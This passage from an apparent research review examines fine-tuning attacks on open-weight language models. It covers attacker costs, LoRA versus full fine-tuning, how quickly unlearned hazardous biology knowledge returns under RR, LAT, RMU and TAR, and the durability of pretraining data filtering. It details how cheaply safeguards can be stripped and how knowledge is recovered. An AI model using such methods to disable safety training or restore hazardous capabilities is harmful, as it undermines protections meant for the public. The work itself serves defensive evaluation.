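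Extra steps also cost little. If 3,000 steps cost $30, in line with the earlier estimate of tens of dollars for thousands of steps, each step costs one cent. *HARC* reports that circuit breakers partly resisted the attack for about 240 examples longer than ordinary refusal training did. In batches of 8, that would be 30 extra steps, or 30 cents. A defense would have to last a million steps to cost the attacker $10,000 in steps alone. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from older research on adversarial attacks that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

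Searching for good settings isn't expensive either. In the February version of TamperBench, a 40-trial search took roughly three hours on one high-end processor, which would cost about $6 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If only one trial in 400 succeeded against a defense, an attacker would need about ten such searches on average, or 30 hours and $60.

An attacker who needs more examples can often reuse ones that other people have already collected, as Zloczower and colleagues did for all 9,000 of theirs. Needing more examples would become a real obstacle only if the defense resisted existing collections and forced each attacker to write new ones. At an assumed $5 to write and check each one, 240 more examples would cost $1,200 and take some expertise.

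Sharing the modified model further lowers the cost per user. If one person spends $10,000 on an attack and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $10 each. A delay therefore has to discourage even the most determined and best-funded person willing to publish the modified model, not just most people.

The attacker can also look for another way in. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that tests of open-weight models concentrate too much on fine-tuning, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states at much lower cost. They can also choose a different model. What matters is the cheapest of these options:

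cost to the attacker = min(fine-tune this model, attack it without training, use another model)

If a defense raises the first cost from $30 to $3,000 but a prompt attack costs $50, the attacker pays $50. If an undefended model of similar ability can be fine-tuned for $30, the defense adds nothing to the attacker's cost. All 21 models in TamperBench were compromised, so attackers have plenty of alternatives for most purposes. A delay is most useful in a model that is clearly more capable than any other open-weight model, and only if the model also resists attacks that don't involve training. RR and LAT offer some protection against prompt attacks, though a good multi-turn attack got past both.

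Smaller delays can be useful when someone other than the attacker controls the training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data doesn't want to keep training until the model stops refusing, and CRL preserved more refusals in that setting. A fine-tuning service can limit the number of steps and examples a customer may use. If a defense reliably lasted for 400 harmful examples, a provider that allowed only 200 would have a margin of safety. The provider would first have to test the 400-example figure with tuned settings and several seeds.

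## Does it matter whether the attacker uses LoRA or full fine-tuning?

An attacker who tunes the hyperparameters for both LoRA and full fine-tuning can expect about the same final result from either. It is unknown which method gets there in fewer steps, because no published experiment appears to measure when harmful behavior begins under both methods on the same model. The choice matters more to someone testing a defense, since a model that resists one method may fail against the other.

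### How much compliance each method restores

Hossain and colleagues offer the best comparison because they searched for good settings separately for each method. Across their 21 models, the average StrongREJECT score reached 0.82 after full fine-tuning on harmful examples and 0.81 after LoRA. Each search used 40 trials, but the LoRA searches also varied the rank, so there were more combinations to cover, which alone could explain the 0.01 gap.

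The February version of the benchmark slightly favored LoRA instead. LoRA scored at least as high as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, with a similar or smaller loss of general ability. If the two methods were equally good and never tied, LoRA would win on 14 or more models about 9 percent of the time by chance. The tally also counts ties in LoRA's favor, which makes such a result even more likely. Many of the models are closely related, so they aren't 21 independent tests.

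The training data seems to matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most harmful attack in the benchmark, even though Hossain and colleagues ran all three versions of it with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

Both averages are subject to the benchmark's limit on lost accuracy. Without that limit, the harshest full fine-tuning run lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by about 41 percentage points.

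Research on ordinary fine-tuning also finds a small gap. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine Qwen and Llama models on four companies' datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had equal or lower loss on held-out examples in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement while training only 3.1 to 12.6 percent as many parameters. The gap may matter even less in a harmful fine-tuning attack, because the attack doesn't have to teach the model a new skill.

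There is less evidence for RR and LAT. In their text, Hossain and colleagues report refusal rates for these two models only as averages over all the malicious attacks, which can hide a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Why equal steps are not equal treatment

Che and colleagues ran two closely matched attacks on their nine refusal models, one using LoRA and the other full fine-tuning. Both used 64 examples, a batch size of 8, 8 steps and the same learning rate.

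The chart gives no separate scores for this pair. The LoRA figure for each model covers four runs of up to 16 steps, and the full fine-tuning figure covers two runs of up to 8 steps. If each figure shows the most successful run, the LoRA result was chosen from twice as many runs, with up to twice as many steps.

Even so, the two methods raised the LAT model's score almost equally (by 0.20 and 0.21), but only one clearly raised the TAR model's. Similar results against one defense are therefore weak evidence that the methods will perform similarly against another.

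Separate scores for the matched pair would not have settled the question either, because the same learning rate has different effects in the two methods. The first step shows why. Let G be the gradient for one weight matrix and η the learning rate. In LoRA's added product BA, B starts at zero, so the gradient for A, which is BᵀG, is also zero and only B changes. Under plain gradient descent, the first step changes the model's weights by

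full fine-tuning: −ηG

LoRA: −ηGAᵀA

If a hypothetical layer has two weights, with G = (1, 1), A = (0.5, 0) and η = 0.1, full fine-tuning changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.1), while LoRA changes them by (−0.025, 0). Making LoRA's learning rate four times as high would give the first weight the same change as full fine-tuning, but the second weight still wouldn't change. Real training software rescales the gradients and usually multiplies BA by a constant, so the ratio between LoRA's changes and those of full fine-tuning will be different in practice.

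The effect of a LoRA step also grows during training. As the B matrix gets larger, changes to the A matrix begin to affect the output too, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines. LoRA's early steps are therefore its weakest, which puts it at a disadvantage in an 8-step attack. The study found preliminary evidence that LoRA's learning rate needs to be raised even more for runs of under about 100 steps than for longer ones.

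Thinking Machines' customer guide, *lora primer*, puts the best learning rate for LoRA at about 10 times the best one for full fine-tuning, and warns that people often forget to change it when they switch methods. O'Neill and colleagues found a median ratio of about 33. The ratio also depends on how the software sets up LoRA's added matrices. For one setup, the theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that the best rates for the two methods may be the same.

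Che and colleagues used the same learning rate for both attacks, and it was much closer to the rate O'Neill and colleagues found best for full fine-tuning than to their best rate for LoRA. The comparison by Che and colleagues therefore probably understates what LoRA can do in 8 steps, although the best rate for harmful fine-tuning may differ from the best rate for a company's documents.

Raising LoRA's learning rate by a fixed factor wouldn't guarantee a fair test either. Of the 1,008 runs that O'Neill and colleagues planned, 38 did no better than the untrained model, and all 38 were LoRA runs at the highest learning rate. A fair comparison would require tuning each method separately for the same small budget and recording when each reaches the compliance threshold. TamperBench did the tuning but reported only the final scores.

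### Testing a defense with only one method

Che and colleagues found larger differences between the methods in their unlearning experiments, which covered 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with suppressed biology knowledge. LoRA recovered more knowledge in some cases and full fine-tuning recovered more in others. The better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

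They also grouped the attacks by how similarly they performed across the models. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed less alike than prompt attacks and attacks on the model's activations did. Some of this difference may come from other settings, because the attacks also used different texts, learning rates and numbers of steps. Still, a developer who tested with only one of the two methods would have underestimated the risk for some models.

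A defense that simulates one kind of attack during training could be especially prone to this problem. TAR's refusal version is trained only against full fine-tuning, and LoRA attacks largely broke the biology version in its developers' tests. A developer could add LoRA to the simulated attacks, but that would not cover new kinds of attack.

In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against both full fine-tuning and methods that train only a small number of parameters.

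TAR models resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some initializations and failed from others. LoRA starts from a different point on every run because its A matrix begins with random values. Qi and colleagues saw similar variation in full fine-tuning when they changed only the order of the examples. A single run of each method could therefore make either one look stronger by chance.

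These results don't carry over directly to RR and LAT because, unlike TAR, those defenses don't simulate fine-tuning, so neither was built to resist a particular fine-tuning method. RR may still be connected to LoRA in another way.

### Is RR easier to undo with LoRA?

Zou and colleagues trained RR itself with LoRA. One might therefore expect a LoRA attack to undo it more easily than full fine-tuning does.

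The algebra gives this idea some support. If W₀ is one of the original weight matrices, the defended model has W₀ + BA in its place. An attacker's LoRA adds a second product, B′A′. If the attacker trains the same layers with at least the same rank, one possible solution is B′ = −B and A′ = A, which gives

W₀ + BA − BA = W₀

A small LoRA update can thus remove RR completely, which would be impossible if RR had changed the weights in thousands of independent directions.

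There are three reasons to doubt that this makes LoRA the better attack:

- Full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can, including this one. LoRA could only have an advantage in speed.
- The attacker's training doesn't start near the solution. A′ begins with random values, and with a rank of 8 and 4,096 inputs, its rows cover on average only 8 ÷ 4,096, or 0.2 percent, of the squared length of any given direction. Training has to turn A′ toward the directions that matter.
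- Removing RR exactly would only bring back the original Llama-3, which still refuses most direct requests. The attacker wants a model that complies, and the easiest route to that may not pass through the original weights.

Full fine-tuning is also enough by itself, since Tamirisa and colleagues used nothing else to erase RR's advantage.

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They trained circuit breakers with LoRA to suppress biology knowledge, then attacked the model with two LoRA runs and two full fine-tuning runs. But they reported the mean and spread of all four runs together, so the results don't show whether the LoRA attacks worked faster than full fine-tuning. They also had no circuit breakers trained without LoRA for comparison.

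The unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues provide an indirect check, because three of their eight defenses used LoRA and five used full fine-tuning. The table shows the WMDP-Bio accuracy of the best version of each defense. The original model scored 70 percent.

| How the defense was trained | Defenses | Before attack | After the most effective tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | RR and two others | 24–26% | 66–71% |
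| Full fine-tuning | TAR, RepNoise and three others | 26–32% | 36–65% |

Tampering restored more of the knowledge against all three defenses trained with LoRA than against any of the other five. If the order were random, this would happen once in 56 times. But the groups are only one percentage point apart, with RepNoise at 65 percent and RR at 66 percent, and the defenses differ in much more than their use of LoRA. The table also takes the best of six kinds of tampering, some of which don't train the model at all. At most, the table suggests that defenses trained with LoRA are easier to undo in general, not that LoRA is the best way to undo them.

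The conjecture therefore remains untested. Testing it would take two versions of RR made from the same model, one trained with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, and both kinds of attack on each version. These invented onsets show what to look for:

| | Onset under LoRA | Onset under full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RR trained with LoRA | 40 steps | 80 steps |
| RR trained with full fine-tuning, case 1 | 60 steps | 120 steps |
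| RR trained with full fine-tuning, case 2 | 100 steps | 100 steps |

In case 1, LoRA is twice as fast as full fine-tuning against both versions, so its advantage does not depend on how the developer trained RR. In case 2, LoRA is faster only against the version trained with LoRA, as the conjecture predicts. The two versions would also have to be about equally strong before the attack. That may be hard to arrange, because Zou and colleagues found that RR trained less stably when they changed the weights directly.

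## How quickly does removed knowledge return?

In published tests, models that had unlearned hazardous biology through representation rerouting (RR), or through a method combined with latent adversarial training (LAT), regained most of that knowledge within tens of gradient steps. Models originally trained without the material have resisted fine-tuning for longer, but researchers dispute how much of that resistance comes from the missing data.

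### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A few examples can undo refusals on many topics because they all teach the model to comply. But if a model has truly lost a fact, training it on other facts won't bring that one back, so the attacker has to find the fact and teach it.

Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was only hidden. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few biology samples also restored knowledge of computer security that the models had supposedly unlearned, and the reverse worked too. The biology text can't have taught computer security, so the models must have kept that knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore it.

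Developers can also use RR and LAT for unlearning by replacing the harmful requests and answers with a forget set, a collection of papers on the unwanted topic.

Random guessing scores 25 percent on WMDP-Bio, but a small rise above that is weak evidence that knowledge has returned, since the model may only have become better at taking the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, and that three language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when shown only the answer options. They removed the 405 questions that all three models could answer this way, which left 868. They also used a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options.

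### Two examples and twenty steps

Sheshadri and colleagues ran an early relearning test in 2024. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and computer security using RMU, the random-vector method, and gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable. They applied each method with and without LAT. They then trained each resulting model on a single batch of two examples from the forget set for up to 20 steps and kept the highest score from steps 5, 10 and 20.

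Fine-tuning on two examples closed an average of 74.7 percent of the gap to the original model after unlearning without LAT, and 59.9 percent after unlearning with it. Two examples can't contain the answers to a whole test, so most of the knowledge had survived unlearning in every case.

The evidence that LAT slowed relearning is weaker than those averages suggest. In the models unlearned with gradient ascent, relearning raised the biology score from 37.4 to 63.0 percent without LAT and from 26.9 to 55.4 percent with it. The LAT model gained more points (28.5 against 25.6) and finished lower because it started lower. However, the model without LAT had returned to the original score of 62.5 percent, which may have limited its gain. With RMU, the final scores were 50.3 percent without LAT and 43.0 percent with it, but the standard errors over three runs were 5.8 and 7.4 points, about as large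 as the difference.

### Eight unlearning methods on one model

Che and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025. They applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,600 examples from the forget set, and saved eight checkpoints for each method. To choose the best checkpoint, they calculated

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) ÷ (original accuracy − 0.25)

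A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. RR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45 = 0.96, the highest of the eight. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy almost as much but cut general ability by 0.38, so it scored (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45 = 0.09.

The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after the attacks. The share regained is the fraction of lost accuracy that the best tampering attack restored.

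| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share regained | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 7.8 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |

RR again resisted prompt attacks well but tampering attacks poorly. The best prompt attack recovered only 2 points, while the best tampering attack recovered 40.

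Adding LAT to RMU didn't help here. The LAT version retained more of the targeted knowledge both before and after the attack, and it regained a larger share of what it had lost. This contradicts the 2024 result, but the two experiments used different base models and attacks, and Che and colleagues compared only one training run of each method. It therefore remains uncertain whether LAT makes unlearning last longer.

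TAR's 36 percent is weak evidence of resistance, since its conversation score was only 1.2 and its writing often lacked fluency. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which regained at most 1.2 points under a relearning attack because they never recovered from the severe damage unlearning had caused. The size of TAR's recovery is also slightly unclear, since Che and colleagues give its largest rise as 8 points in one place and more than 10 in another.

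The fastest attack tested took a single step on a batch of 64 examples and raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The examples were general biology papers chosen to exclude the hazardous material, so the attack didn't need the forget set. One step on such papers could hardly have taught the models the missing facts.

Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, but their appendix also lists runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. This doesn't affect the single-step result, but the best scores in the table may come from the longer runs, so it is safer to say that RR's knowledge came back within 50 steps than within 16.

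### Steps needed to pass 60 percent

The best tampering score measures how much knowledge came back but not how quickly. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the training steps until WMDP-Bio accuracy passed 60 percent. They trained the models on WMDP-Bio questions, scored them on held-out ones, and stopped after about 510 steps. They ran each attack with three seeds at each of five learning rates, and three of those rates appear here.

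| Model | Accuracy at start | Lowest learning rate | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without unlearning | 48% | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RR | 25% | About 300 steps | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached | 33 steps | 23 steps |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached | 76 steps | 66 steps |

At the lowest learning rate, RR appears to last for hundreds of steps, although the three runs varied widely. At the highest, the RR model took 23 steps to pass 60 percent and a model that had unlearned nothing took 10, so RR added a delay of only 13 steps. TAR lasted longer than RR at the higher rates too, but an attacker would still get past it in under 100 steps.

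Newer methods may do better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defense to an existing unlearning method on Zephyr-7B. After the model relearned from 60 samples, its accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 36 percent with the defense and 63 percent without it. This is a clear gain, but the defense's own developers measured it, and at one small budget. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the knowledge returned after enough epochs with every unlearning method it tested, so the methods differed only in how quickly it returned.

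*Distance Is Not Enough* also found that attacks were much weaker without the forgotten examples, which seems to conflict with the result of the single step on harmless biology papers. The subject matter may explain the difference. That paper tested models on facts about invented authors, and learning about one author doesn't help a model recall another. Biology papers share vocabulary and concepts, so training on one part of the field could more easily reactivate the rest.

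### Leaving the material out of training

If post-training only hides knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered the pretraining data and trained their models from scratch.

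Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The strong version discarded every flagged document, 8 to 9 percent of the total. A weaker version used a trained classifier to keep some of the harmless ones during the last part of training. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

The table compares the unfiltered model with the one that had the strong filter, before any attack.

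| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 harder questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden, and it lost little general ability. The unfiltered model with circuit breakers, alone or combined with LAT, did slightly better than the filtered model on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden.

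The differences were much larger under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the 24,453 papers of the forget set for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps in batches of 16. The filtered models resisted throughout, which O'Brien and colleagues report is more than ten times as long as circuit breakers lasted, with or without LAT. The paper plots recovery at each training budget but gives no individual scores, so the exact step at which each defense failed is uncertain.

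Harmless training also affected the defenses differently. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

### How the attack compares with earlier ones

O'Brien and colleagues list the longest attacks in ten earlier studies to show that theirs was the most extensive. The longest earlier run in their table had 3,000 steps. The table needs some care:

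- It repeats the figures of 16 steps and 128 examples for Che and colleagues, whose appendix includes longer runs with more examples.
- It gives 500 steps for Tamirisa and colleagues, who at one point reported attacks of up to 5,000.
- It shows how long each team trained, not how many steps it took to break a defense. Some runs continued well after the attack had succeeded.

Correcting the first two entries wouldn't change the order, since 10,000 steps would still be the largest figure. But the table can't show that filtering lasts 200 or 600 times as long as another defense.

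Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is not a large obstacle. The four attack runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. The need for such data gives knowledge removal an advantage over defenses of refusals, which an attacker can target with existing collections of harmful requests and answers. But no one has yet measured how good the data would have to be, so any estimate of a real attack's cost is a guess.

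### Why missing knowledge might return more slowly

Unlearning after pretraining often makes one broad change that affects many facts together. An attacker who reverses that change recovers all of them, including facts that never appear in the attack data. A model that never learned the facts has to learn each one from the new data, so the amount of training needed should grow with the amount of missing knowledge.

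Results from protein language models also fit this account. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtered abilities were harder to recover in larger models. Larger models learn more from the same data, so filtering removes more from them.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to go further by suppressing a topic throughout pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with up to about one billion parameters. They filtered the medical documents out of the data, then added one step of gradient ascent on some of those documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. The table gives the results for the largest size.

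| Method | Training text needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual words and word parts | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents and suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

RMU added little to filtering, which is consistent with how quickly it failed elsewhere. Suppression during pretraining added a lot, and its advantage grew with model size.

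The absolute amounts are surprisingly small. O'Brien and colleagues used about 30,500 tokens per step, so 0.10 million tokens would be about 3 of their steps and 2.09 million about 70. The measure probably explains part of this, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary, long before it can answer difficult questions. Even so, the finding that filtering resists 10,000 steps is about particular models, data and tests, not filtering in general.

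### A challenge to the filtering result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that missing information cannot guarantee slow recovery. They give a very small example. Suppose a model computes a × x, the right answer is always x, where x is 1 or −1, and the developer releases the model with a = 0. It always outputs zero, so its answers contain no information about x. The loss is

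½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the gradient is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model had no knowledge of the answers before that step, but its weights were arranged so that one step was enough to learn them. How fast a model learns therefore depends on how its weights respond to training as well as on the knowledge it already has.

Rosati and colleagues then tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. A model's weights can be changed so that its outputs stay identical but it responds differently to training. Without additional training or data, they rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn more slowly. They fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps with three seeds.

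| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker can change the weights. The results on the training questions support this, because the filtered model caught up completely after its weights were changed. Held-out questions test knowledge better, since a model can memorize answers it has trained on. On those, the filtered model was still 6 points behind, down from 15. Scores varied by 2 to 5 points between seeds, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance.

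The comparison also favors the challenge because it sets a filtered model that had been sped up against an unfiltered model that had not, although an attacker could presumably speed up both. Training for 293 steps on test questions is also a different attack from training for 10,000 steps on papers. Still, the experiment shows that O'Brien and colleagues' result depends partly on the form in which the weights were released, and future tests of filtering should let the attacker change that form.

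### What filtering cannot cover

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of research papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using it, which is the clearest benefit of combining the two defenses. The combination also resisted prompts with worked examples and attacks on the activations better than filtering alone, but it improved resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

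No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. One would expect this if fine-tuning disables the circuit breakers and the abstract supplies what filtering left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the danger may be limited when the source is easy to find, because a person with a search tool could read it without the model's help.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining. It adds little to the cost of a new model, but a developer who wants to apply it to an existing model has to train that model again. O'Brien and colleagues spent up to $476,000 on computing for pretraining, and their models were still weaker than other open-weight models of similar size. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defenses, but notes that researchers have not established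 which training content produces which abilities. A filter may therefore miss text that teaches the unwanted material indirectly.

Filtering protects refusals much less. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. A model can learn from ordinary text all the language it needs to write a threatening message.
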